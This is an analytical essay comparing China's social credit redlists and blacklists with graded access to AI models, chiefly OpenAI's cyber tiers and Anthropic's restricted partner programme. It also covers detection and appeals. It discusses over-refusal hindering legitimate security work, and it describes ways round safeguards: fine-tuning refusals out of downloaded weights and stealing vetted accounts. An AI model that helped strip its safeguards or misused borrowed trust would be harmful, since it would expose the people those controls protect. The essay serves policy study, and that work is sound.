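# China's Graded Redlists and Blacklists as a Model for Tiered Access to AI Systems

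## What the Chinese lists are and what tiered access to AI means

China's social credit system is a collection of government programmes that track whether people, companies and other organisations obey the law, and reward or restrict them accordingly. It works mainly through lists. A blacklist names people or organisations that an authority has found to have committed a specified violation, and those listed face restrictions such as exclusion from government procurement. A redlist, the Chinese term for a positive list, names people or organisations that receive praise or easier treatment, such as fewer inspections.

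Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related problem, because a model that helps a security engineer find a flaw in a program can also help a criminal exploit it. Developers, and increasingly governments, therefore decide who may use which model and on what conditions. An access tier is one level of permission, with its own entry conditions. China has run national lists for more than a decade, and its experience of who decides, what evidence they use and what errors they make is relevant to these newer choices about AI.

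### Who keeps the lists

The list-keeper, the body that decides who is on a Chinese list and maintains the records, differs from list to list. *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, counts 47 institutions involved in shaping the system, some with conflicting aims. According to the law firm CMS, whose guide for companies covers developments up to April 2026, any state department at county level or above may list a company, and some departments may authorise national industry associations to do so.

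The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and the People's Bank of China, its central bank, lead work on the lists. Together they issue the basic list of punishments, a national table that gives the violation, legal basis and enforcing body for each permitted restriction. The 2025 edition ran to 37 pages and compiled measures that other laws and rules already contained. A new edition followed in March 2026. *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in the business news outlet Yicai, argues that this edition mainly serves to limit punishment, though it looks like a tightening, because it should keep departments and localities from widening their measures and keep one lapse from following a person for life. The same two agencies have since issued a matching list of rewards. Wei (2026), in *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that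 it contains more than 200 rewards, some from government departments and others from airlines, financial firms and internet companies.

The courts keep the judgment defaulter list, which names those who have not carried out a court judgment. It accounts for most blacklistings. MERICS found that in the 28 cities that served as models for the national system, 70 to 90 per cent of blacklistings concerned people who could pay a debt or a court-ordered fine but refused to.

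Sector regulators keep blacklists for their own fields. The national financial regulator's rules for such a list, for instance, took effect on 1 October 2026. *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成* (Ni, 2026) reports that the grounds include obtaining a loan by fraud, obtaining an official licence by deception or bribery, and losing a business licence as a penalty. Provinces and cities add their own grounds. Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai, adopted most of the national environmental rules but also allowed its environmental department to blacklist for any violation the department "believes" should count.

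The lists' names also vary. CMS found agencies using "List of Joint Discipline for Credit Loss" for a blacklist and "List of Joint Incentives for Credit Keeping" for a redlist, and some also keep a close-watch list. A redlisting does not offset a blacklisting, and a company that the tax authority has redlisted loses that status once customs blacklists it.

The system directly affects a small share of the population. MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies in the 28 model cities, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the cities' combined population. It put the share of companies blacklisted nationwide at 1.1 per cent in 2019. MERICS concluded that one of the system's main purposes is to deter everyone else through public lists and press reports about punishments.

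### From the 2014 outline to the 2025 guideline

The system grew out of financial credit. In the early 1990s Chinese officials wanted ratings that would help banks lend in rural areas, where many people and small firms had no documented financial history. From 2011 the aims widened to include food safety, pollution, labour violations and corruption. The State Council, China's cabinet, turned these aims into a national programme in 2014 with its Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014–2020). The programme created no new substantive duties for people or companies. According to MERICS, agencies use the system to enforce existing laws, including repressive ones such as censorship rules.

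A company that one regulator had punished could start again in another city or trade, because agencies were notoriously reluctant to share records. In the years after the outline, government departments signed memoranda of understanding to exchange names and act on one another's findings. Under this system of joint punishment, many agencies restrict a person or company that one agency or court has listed. The leadership's principle was "once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". For example, a court may list a company that ignores a judgment, and a procurement office with no connection to the case then rejects the company's bid.

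Joint punishment made each listing more serious, while local officials kept finding new reasons to list people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some cities blacklisted residents for not wearing a mask. Anqing, one of the model cities, blacklisted a person for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected patient. Chinese news outlets criticised several of these decisions as arbitrary. In December 2020, the State Council's General Office issued an opinion requiring a legal basis for blacklists and their punishments. Guidelines from the same period narrowed what counts as "severe untrustworthiness". According to MERICS, it now requires a serious violation of the law together with a major threat to health and safety, disruption of the market, or failure to perform national defence obligations.

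The current framework dates from March 2025, when the General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued a guideline with 23 measures. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to improve social credit system* (2025), the planning commission acknowledged inconsistent rules and insufficient information sharing as reasons for the guideline.

The most important passage on blacklists is the twelfth measure of *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), a guideline from the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council. It lets an agency create a blacklist in a new field on the basis of a national law, an administrative regulation, a local regulation, or a policy document from the Party centre or the State Council. But to take away someone's rights or add to their duties, the agency needs a law or regulation, not just a policy document.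 Local regulations qualify in both cases, so provinces keep considerable room to punish in their own way. Each sector's regulator must also set out in formal rules how someone gets on and off its list. The same measure calls for new blacklists in real estate, the internet, the labour market and longer-term energy contracts.

China still has no general statute on social credit. A first draft circulated within the government for review in December 2020. A public draft followed on 14 November 2022, and CMS knew of no further news about it in April 2026. In September 2023 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, put the law in the second category of its five-year plan, for bills to be submitted when conditions are ripe. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, translated the plan and cautioned that such plans are not binding. The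 2025 guideline again called for the law. However, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislative plan for 2026 as revised on 20 April, does not include it among the 15 bills under continued review, the 19 bills for a first reading or the preparatory projects. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. The legislature can take up unlisted bills, but early passage looks unlikely. Until a law passes, the lists rest on sector laws, local regulations, departmental rules and the central policy documents.

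### Two common errors

China has no national score for every citizen, though many foreign accounts describe one, and according to MERICS an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan. Some cities run points schemes, which are voluntary, and the 2025 guideline allows local governments to evaluate individuals only as a reference for giving rewards. Part of the confusion comes from Sesame Credit, a commercial trust rating from Alibaba that many people have mistaken for the state system. The position of companies is less settled. The State Council's General Office has announced a framework for evaluating corporate credit, described in Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026), and CMS expects it to lead to a unified company rating.

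China has a single registry in the sense that the state owns all the lists and its agencies honour one another's listings, but the records are kept in many places rather than in one enormous database. The 2025 guideline makes the central credit platform (the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, through which state bodies pool records) the hub and requires sharing by default, with exceptions. Practice has lagged well behind. MERICS cited figures in 2021 showing that only 10 to 25 per cent of the records in various sector blacklists effectively reached the central databases. Research for the Leiden University dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* also suggests that local variation and competition between agencies shape the system, which outsiders often take to be centralised.

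One wrong entry can get a person refused in many places, as it could with a single registry, even when the underlying data are scattered and incomplete. Scattered data may make this worse, since a correction in one place does not necessarily reach the others.

### How a developer grades access to a model

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training, together with the software that runs them. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. Each request normally comes from an account. The developer's system checks what that account is allowed to do, passes the request to the model, and may filter both the request and the answer before the user sees anything. Because every request goes through this system, the developer can set different conditions for different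 users, change them at short notice, and cut off a user's access.

The most obvious way to grade access is by user, with different permissions for an anonymous visitor, a customer with a verified identity and a hospital with a signed contract. A developer can also grade by capability. It may offer a weaker model to everyone and a stronger one to a few, or let some users ask the model questions but not have it run programs unattended.

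Safeguards can vary too, though this is harder to see from outside. Two customers may use the same model behind different filters. If both ask for working code to attack a piece of software, one may be refused while the other, who belongs to a security team the developer has vetted, gets the code. This kind of tier, open only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, is called trusted access.

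Such control is never complete, even for a hosted model, because customers can lend or resell their accounts and vetted users can pass answers to other people. But the developer can at least look for signs of this in its records and close the accounts involved.

Once people can download a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer check their accounts or withdraw service. Filters on the developer's servers no longer apply. Refusals trained into the model remain, but users can weaken or remove them with further training. The developer may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but to enforce it, the developer must discover the breach and go to court. Screening the people who ask for the weights helps only until one of them passes on a copy.

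In practice the difference is a little smaller. The largest downloadable models need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can set its own tiers. Those tiers apply only to that company's customers, and a user who dislikes them can switch to another host or, with enough money, buy the computers.

### Permission to release and permission to use

Permission to release a model is separate from permission to use it. Release permission covers whether and when a developer may make a model available, and whether it may do so as a hosted service or as a download. Once a model is available, use permission covers what a particular person or organisation may do with it. Medicine has the same division, since a regulator licenses a drug for sale and a doctor decides whether a given patient should have it.

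Governments can combine permission to release a model with permission to use it through an approved-customer list, which names the organisations allowed to use the model before general release or instead of it. A mistaken release of a hosted model is partly reversible, because the developer can later narrow the access tiers or withdraw the model. Permission to release downloadable weights is in practice permission for anyone to use the model, and nobody can reliably take the weights back.

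Chinese blacklists and redlists mostly concern use. An authority judges the conduct of a person or company and then widens or narrows what that party may do. The comparison with AI tiers is analytical, and there is no evidence here that AI developers copied the Chinese system. The two also differ considerably. A Chinese listing is backed by the state and can lead to the loss of a public-sector job, whereas a developer acting alone can withdraw only its own service, and a rival may take the customer. Both systems still need someone to admit users, establish violations, match restrictions to them and keep the records.

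Two questions remain. The first is whether per-violation restrictions, each of which follows from one specified violation and covers only the activity concerned, work where a unified score does not. A unified score is one number or grade that combines conduct in several areas and decides treatment in all of them. A developer faces this choice whenever a customer breaks a rule, since it can remove access to the capability involved or lower the customer's overall standing. The second question is where a system fails when everyone in it depends on a single state-controlled registry, and what drawbacks other ways of keeping the records would have.

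## How a person or company gets onto a positive list

A Chinese redlist usually makes business easier for someone who could already operate, while a trusted-access tier gives a customer something the AI model would otherwise refuse. This difference affects how much the list-keeper checks before admitting anyone and how serious a mistake is.

### Taxpayers, traders and model citizens

The list of Class A taxpayers is one of the more methodical Chinese redlists. The tax authorities grade companies every year and publish the names of those with an A; companies do not apply. Under the 2014 rules, officials deducted points for lapses such as late filing or late payment, and a company needed at least 90 points out of 100 to get an A. A company less than three years old could not get one, even if its record was clean. New rules replaced these in July 2025 and kept the letter grades.

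Chinese companies need official invoices to account for value-added tax. Under the 2014 rules, a company with an A could collect three months' supply at once. After three years in a row with an A, it could use a fast lane at the tax office or get help from a dedicated official. The status lasts only until the next grading, and a company can lose it sooner if customs blacklists it.

Companies must apply to join the customs programme for certified traders. Under rules in force from November 2021, customs officers examine the applicant's internal controls, finances, legal record and supply-chain security. Once a company is certified, officers inspect its goods at less than a fifth of the average rate for ordinary companies. Customs services in some other countries also recognise the certificate. Officers re-examine the company every five years and can withdraw its status if it no longer meets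 the standard.

In both programmes the test and the benefit concern the same activity. A company that pays its taxes on time can deal with the tax office more easily. Redlists for moral or political merit lack this link, and outsiders can struggle to tell how anyone qualifies.

*Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied the records that Beijing's social credit website published in 2018. The redlist had 1,206,944 entries in 24 categories. Only 2,174 of them named individuals: 1,557 "Taxi Stars", 603 "Five-Star Volunteers" and 14 tour guides. Companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, appeared as Class A taxpayers. Companies also appeared for "Harmonious Labor Relations" or as an "Excellent Contributor to Developing Chinese Socialism". The records did not include entry criteria, but no Five-Star Volunteer had fewer than 1,500 hours of service, so the researchers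 guessed that 1,500 was the threshold.

Blacklist entries were much more informative than redlist entries. All 131,485 entries the researchers collected for companies with unpaid debts included a reason, and all 422 entries for people banned from the securities market cited financial law. No redlist entry included a reason. Redlist entries also lacked the 18-digit code that identifies a Chinese company, which must make it harder for another agency to match a name to the right firm and reward it.

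Engelmann and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. Rewards are scarce, so exact instructions for earning them might attract more claimants than the state could satisfy. Such instructions might also encourage people to behave well only for the reward. The national website's stories about model citizens fit this idea. In the 20 that the researchers read closely, the model citizens put the common good first and turned down any money they were offered. A more mundane explanation is that officials filled the blacklists from existing legal records, which already contained reasons. The data support this explanation best, because 95.6 per cent of the debtor entries went online on a single day in June 2018.

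The study covered published records from one city, and a redlist entry that gives no reason can still rest on a clear rule. For example, a company could look up the pass mark for Class A in the tax rules, though it would have had more trouble finding the criteria for being listed as an excellent contributor to Chinese socialism. The national list of rewards has since made the benefits of good standing clearer, regardless of how a person or company gets onto a redlist.

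### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on programming tasks for hours or days. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered honest security work. The company therefore offered individuals an automated identity check and invited a limited set of organisations to use more permissive models.

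In April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that access would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. It could also analyse compiled programs for flaws or malicious behaviour without their source code. OpenAI gave it first to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

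OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the tiers differ with an example in which a user asks for a working attack on a publicly documented flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help instead. For a vetted user, the same model writes the attack code and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for attacking live targets and tests it on a practice server. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly to be more permissive, so the main benefit of the top tier was fewer refusals rather than extra skill.

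The programme is now called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates its launch to May and its two current tiers, Blue and Red, to August. Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Red adds authorised attack work, such as penetration testing, in which a team breaks into a system with the owner's permission.

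OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often each tier completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login check. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model with Blue access 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, 95.0 per cent. The figures come from OpenAI's own test, but the gap is so wide that the details of the test hardly matter. Blue access makes ordinary defensive work smoother but barely increases access to advanced attack work.

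OpenAI added a further approval step on 5 November 2026, when it released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing repairs. Fearing misuse, the company at first limited it to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). An organisation with Red access needs separate approval to use it.

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, hold a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device that the user must have with them to log in. They then go through an identity check. OpenAI warns that completing every step does not guarantee approval, nor does making a purchase or signing a contract. Individuals cannot apply for Red access.

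OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for companies. The company fills in a form about its work. Persona, an identity-checking firm, then verifies the business, and OpenAI separately reviews whether the applicant is suitable. The controls are still off after approval, and an administrator at the company has to switch them on for particular employees or projects. The company therefore decides which of its own staff are admitted.

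| Tier | Who can get it | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | No security vetting | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity or business check, intended use; a security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Separate review, stronger verification, company-controlled login | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
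| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with further approval | Approval for this model; by default, a list of permitted network addresses for software access | OpenAI's newest specialised security model |

Access can end without any misconduct. Existing individual users had to register a security key by 1 October 2026 or lose their place. OpenAI's action plan of April 2026, as summarised by the trade news site TechInformed, lets the company respond to abuse by blocking more requests, cutting a customer's quota, demanding a new login, moving the customer down a tier or removing access altogether. The plan also places stricter duties on users as their access widens, with legal declarations, security commitments and monitoring for the most trusted.

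### Selection by the developer

Anthropic gave access more narrowly in the spring of 2026. Its Project Glasswing let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of partners at about 40 organisations. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release, and said it had no plans for one.

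A short list lets a developer know 40 organisations well, agree with each on what it will examine, and notice quickly if one behaves oddly. The developer can also choose the organisations whose software the most people depend on. But a capable defender outside the list has no qualification to work towards, because the developer chooses who is on it. In this respect Glasswing was closer to the merit redlists than to the customs programme, though Anthropic had much stronger reasons for caution.

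Biology has had vetted access for longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered a less restricted version to selected customers in biodefence and the life sciences. OpenAI assessed the purpose of their work and their biosafety and security controls, and still blocked help with weapons. Checking laboratory controls makes sense because biologists work with physical material that can escape or go missing, whereas a security researcher can test an attack on an isolated computer and then wipe the machine.

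### Starting from permission or from refusal

A Chinese company can bid for public contracts, borrow money and trade without first proving its good character. A blacklist takes away some of that freedom after a violation, while a redlist adds convenience. With dangerous AI capabilities, by contrast, the model refuses everyone by default, and the developer then lifts the refusal for users it has checked.

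The contrast holds for the blacklists and for the small set of AI capabilities that developers regard as dangerous. It doesn't hold more widely, because China licenses many trades in advance, as other countries do, and AI developers let almost anyone use a model for ordinary work.

The better starting point depends mostly on whether someone can repair the harm. When a person refuses to pay a court-ordered debt, the creditor loses money and time, but the court can still collect, and restrictions on travel or spending add pressure to pay. Waiting for the violation is reasonable here because nobody could predict it well and most borrowers repay. By contrast, an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers may kill patients before anyone identifies the attacker, and a pathogen can go on spreading after its maker is in prison. Closing the offender's account afterwards only prevents a second offence.

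A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of users who would misuse a capability, H the harm each of them would do, and B the benefit from each honest user. Opening the capability to everyone is better than closing it to everyone only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H.

If one user in 10,000 would misuse a tool, giving people access does more good than harm only if the harm from that user is less than 9,999 times the benefit from an honest one. A tool that drafts letters easily meets this condition, but one that helps to make a pathogen may do more harm than good even if dangerous users are far rarer. A blacklist lowers the harm from each wrongdoer (H) by stopping them from continuing, so it works best when the harm builds up over many acts. When the first act does most of the damage, the developer can change little except the share of users who would misuse the tool (p),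 which vetting lowers.

Wrongly refusing an applicant can also do harm, because an attacker may reach the applicant's systems before the developer corrects the mistake and admits the applicant. Refusal protects people only while the capability is hard to find elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many models with strong security skills would soon be widely available, including some that anyone could download. Once that happens, a developer that turns away an honest engineer loses the benefit of admitting them and prevents very little harm. The case for default refusal is therefore strongest in biology and for the newest security models, and it weakens as similar models spread.

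### Does vetting favour large organisations?

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) argues that vetting protects companies with money for compliance and leaves out the independent programmers who maintain the open-source software those companies rely on. O'Shei worries that these volunteers will have to deal with flaws discovered by other people's AI tools without having a comparable tool. The post includes no figures, but parts of OpenAI's own rules support its argument.

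OpenAI replied in April that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It promised clear, objective criteria and more automatic checks, for small users as well as large ones. About a week after Anthropic chose its partners, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

By September 2026 the programme had grown to cover thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which also announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers and nonprofits to apply for a subsidy but does not promise them funding or access to a model. Separately, OpenAI had given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning by April.

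These measures address the objection fairly well for basic defensive work, since most professional programmers can get a paid plan and a security key. They address it poorly for advanced work, because an independent maintainer cannot apply for Red and so cannot get the model that completes 95 per cent of advanced requests. The gap also widens with each new release. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed fewer refusals under Blue for GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but ordinary safeguards for GPT-6.2, its newest general series.

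How much the maintainer loses depends on the task. When OpenAI tested models on finding flaws in a code collection and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because its reports were shorter. The specialised model was better at judging how serious a newly found flaw was. Blue may be nearly enough for someone who wants to find and repair bugs, but someone who has to prove that a bug is exploitable before a busy project will fix it loses more.

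The admission criteria are also less objective than the April promise suggests. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but gives no weights or pass mark. The last criterion favours a company that protects millions of customers. This is sensible because one approval then protects many people, but it puts a volunteer with one important program at a disadvantage. The Chinese tax authorities' criteria were clearer, although their three-year rule also favoured established companies.

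Under its plan, OpenAI would reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security contractors and industry bodies. TechInformed pointed out that this moves some of the risk to the contractors. Contractors use remote-management tools to look after their clients' computers, and TechInformed cited a report by the security company Guardz in which misuse of such tools made up 26 per cent of detected threats. An intruder who takes over one contractor may reach many clients, and could do more damage if the contractor has access to a permissive AI model.

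### What an identity check cannot show

An identity check can establish that an applicant is a real person and that a company exists, and a review of past work adds some evidence of competence, but neither shows what the applicant intends to do with the next request. A penetration tester with a good reputation may have permission to attack one bank and be tempted to try another, and the requests to the model would look much the same. OpenAI makes users promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. The promise gives OpenAI grounds to act later, but the company cannot check every permission in advance.

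People and companies also change after admission. An employee may become angry with an employer, or a security firm may be sold. A business check in March is weak evidence of who will be using the account in October, especially since the customer's administrator chooses the users. The Chinese programmes have the same weakness because they grade taxpayers only once a year and review customs status every five years. A tax office can tolerate a year's delay because a formerly honest company usually does limited damage in that time, but a developer of a security model has to watch how customers use it.

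Monitoring users conflicts with some customers' wish for privacy. Some organisations have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their requests, and others reach its models through another company's cloud service. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access in such cases because it would see less about who is using the model and why. It generally requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through its API under the no-retention arrangement to accept an additional safety process.

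A criminal can also gain access without applying, by taking over a vetted account. The criminal then inherits all the trust in that account, which makes vetted accounts more valuable to steal than ordinary ones. OpenAI has tightened its login rules for this reason. Individual users must give up passwords and text-message codes, and a physical key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture anything reusable. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of permitted network addresses makes a stolen software credential useless from most other places. These measures stop many common thefts, but not an intruder who takes control of a defender's computer after the defender has logged in. From then on, only the pattern of requests can reveal the intruder.

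## How a violation is established, recorded and contested

When a Chinese court blacklists a debtor, there is usually already a ruling that the debtor owes something. An AI developer that closes an account for misuse has no such ruling. It works out what happened from conversations and technical records, applies rules it wrote itself, and decides any appeal.

### From a judgment to the list

In October 2015 a driver surnamed Huang hit a cyclist in Tangshan, a city east of Beijing. The cyclist died after two years of treatment. A court ordered Huang to pay 850,000 yuan, and she still owes the family almost 700,000. Dahe Daily (2026), in *“唐山教科书式老赖”案发十一年仍拖欠赔偿金*, reported that the city's intermediate court cancelled Huang's gift of about 400,000 yuan to her daughter in December 2025. The daughter then missed the payment deadline in an enforcement notice. A court restricted her spending on 31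 May 2026, and her name appeared on the judgment defaulter list the next day.

Missing a deadline is not enough for a listing. The list's rules, the Supreme People's Court's *关于公布失信被执行人名单信息的若干规定* (2017), require an unmet duty under a judgment or another binding legal document, plus at least one of six grounds:

- The debtor is able to comply but refuses.
- The debtor obstructs enforcement, for example with forged evidence, violence or threats.
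- The debtor evades enforcement through a sham lawsuit or arbitration, or by hiding or transferring property.
- The debtor breaks the rules on reporting property to the court.
- The debtor breaks a court order restricting spending.
- The debtor refuses without good reason to carry out a settlement reached during enforcement.

A court cannot use the first ground if the debtor has given enough security or if the court has already frozen or seized enough property to cover the debt. It cannot list a child on any ground.

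The first ground is hard to prove because the original judgment establishes what the debtor owes, but not whether the debtor can pay. Sometimes the debtor's own spending is the evidence. People's Court Daily (2026), in *“花式”逃债终落空 司法“亮剑”拒执犯罪*, described a businessperson surnamed Lin who kept taking flights despite a listing and a spending restriction. A Shanghai court investigated the trips and found a scheme in which a related company had collected more than 100 million yuan from property sales on Lin's behalf. Lin went to prison for five and a half years.

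According to *信用修复没有方便之门* (Economic Daily, 2026), the courts now try to separate debtors who will not pay from the "honest but unfortunate" who cannot. But a court can impose the spending restriction on anyone who has not complied, whatever the reason, so debtors with no money may be barred from flying even if they have never been on the list.

The enforcement notice must warn the debtor about the list. The creditor can then ask the court to list the debtor, and the court must decide within 15 days. The court can also list a debtor without a request. In either case, the court must give its reasons in a written decision signed by its president. The decision takes effect on the day the court makes it, even if the debtor has not yet received it. The court then enters the record in a national database for publication and notifies government departments, banks and credit-reporting agencies.

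The debtor has no separate right to respond before the decision. Some newer blacklists offer more protection. Ni reported that the financial regulator must notify a person or company in writing that it intends to list them and let them reply first. The market regulator has divided the work between two offices since 15 July 2026. According to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026), the office that investigated and penalised a company passes the case to a credit office, which makes the entry. But the investigators still decide whether the case meets the grounds for listing, so the credit office may catch a clerical error more easily than a wrong finding.

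In 2025, Chinese courts made about 2.34 million listings and held 4,461 people criminally liable for refusing to carry out a ruling, according to Xi Danni's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (2026). The criminal cases involved prosecution for the refusal itself, whereas a listing needs only the enforcing court's decision. The Supreme People's Court acknowledged that irregular enforcement sometimes occurs under heavy caseloads and is fairly common in some regions. It has begun a three-year campaign to tighten 27 steps in the process, but its announcement did not include a count of mistaken listings.

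### Correction and review

A listed person or company can ask the enforcing court for a correction on three grounds: the court should not have listed them, the details are wrong, or the court should already have deleted the entry. The court has 15 days to examine a written request. If it agrees, it must correct the record within three working days. If it refuses, the applicant has 10 days to apply to the next higher court, which has 15 days to decide.

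The listing stays in force while it is being contested. Someone who wins only at the higher court may spend about 40 days on the list after first complaining, plus the time it takes to deliver the decisions and change the record. A company could easily lose a public contract in that time.

These grounds do not cover a mistake in the original judgment. Huang and her daughter, for example, still dispute the police finding that Huang was mainly to blame for the accident, and they would have to reopen that question in separate proceedings. If a court suspends enforcement because of a retrial, it must delete any entry that has no fixed term, and must do so within three working days. A 2022 Supreme People's Court interpretation also lets people claim compensation for some kinds of mistaken enforcement, such as the unlawful seizure of property from someone outside the case.

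Time limits help only people who know they have been listed. Li Xiaolin, a lawyer, learned of his listing in 2016 when an online system blocked him from buying a plane ticket. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Chilling Social Credit Blacklist* (2017) traced the block to a 2015 court order that Li thought he had dealt with.

Zhao (2023), a prosecutor in Suzhou, described a man surnamed Yuan who ignored a call from the court in 2021 because he thought it was a scam. He later discovered that he and his company were on the blacklist. Yuan had finished repaying his mortgage in October 2020, so he suspected a sham lawsuit. But he had missed eight payments in 2016 and 2017, and the bank had sued him. After Zhao explained the files, Yuan agreed to comply with the judgment. The listing had a sound basis, but Yuan apparently learned about the lawsuit years too late to answer it.

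Someone can also end up liable for a debt they do not owe. Procuratorate Daily (2025) reported that prosecutors in Chongqing had cleared a resident surnamed Dai of a nonexistent debt. They became suspicious because the supposed lender applied for enforcement and then abruptly withdrew. If the lender had persisted, the court would have enforced the debt against Dai, whose refusal to pay could have looked like defiance.

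Bank credit records, which are separate from the court's list, can also be corrected late. A businessman surnamed Yang and several partners settled a loan with their bank in 2017. In 2025 Yang found that his credit report still showed it as a bad debt, which had made it harder for him to borrow and do business. You and Zhang (2026), in *债务还清，“不良”征信却难消？*, reported that Yang had to sue before the bank changed the entry to "settled". The law provides a quicker route than suing, since a bank or credit-reporting agency must investigate an objection and reply in writing within 20 days (Liu Xinhai, 2026, *信用出了问题，应该去找谁*). In Yang's case, that period could not start until he noticed the error and objected, eight years after the settlement.

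### How a developer decides that an account broke the rules

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists the company's own detection systems and user reports as two sources of cases. Automated detection often relies on a classifier, a model trained to recognise a particular kind of content, such as requests for malicious code. The classifier scores each exchange, and a high score can block the answer or flag the account. Staff may read the flagged exchanges before the developer acts.

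The strength of this evidence varies widely. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file's digital fingerprint with that of known abuse material, which is close to proof. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material without a known fingerprint, which is a harder judgement.

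Most other misuse leaves nothing similar to match against. Because honest and criminal requests can look alike, the developer has to infer a request's purpose from the rest of the conversation and the account's history.

Anthropic may respond to a violation with a warning, a suspension or a ban. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. For customers who connect their own software to the models, warnings depend on the level of violating behaviour across the whole account, so a company could get a warning because of what its users typed.

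To appeal, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. The appeal goes to the safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems. Anthropic does not commit to a deadline and has warned users that replies are slower than normal after a recent launch. On paper, a Chinese debtor has better procedural rights, with written reasons, fixed time limits and a second court to turn to.

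### When most flags are wrong

A detector that is right about nearly every account it examines can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because honest users far outnumber misusers. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to misusers, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 950 misusers and 9,990 honest users, so only about 9 per cent of its 10,940 flags would be correct.

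Now suppose that a second check of equal quality examines only the flagged accounts, and that its errors are independent of the first detector's.

| Illustrative example | Accounts | After one check | After two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 1,000 | 950 | about 903 |
| Honest users | 999,000 | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | – | 9% | 90% |

The second check removes almost all the false flags but misses about 47 more misusers. It removes that many false flags only if honest users wrongly flagged by the first check are no more likely than other honest users to fail the second. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false flags, 4,995 honest users remain flagged and the share of correct flags rises only to about 15 per cent.

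It is hard to make the two checks independent because both usually rely on the same conversation. If one classifier mistakes an authorised test of a bank's security for an attack, a second classifier trained on similar examples may make the same mistake. A human reviewer knows more about the world, but also knows that the software has flagged the account, and may simply agree with it when busy. Different evidence helps more than a second reading of the same text. For instance, payment records might show that the account belongs to a security company, or the user might produce the bank's written permission.

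Vetting worsens this problem by making misusers rarer. If it reduces them from 1,000 to 100 in a million, fewer than 1 per cent of the same detector's flags will be correct. However, the developer knows who its vetted customers are and can call them before closing an account.

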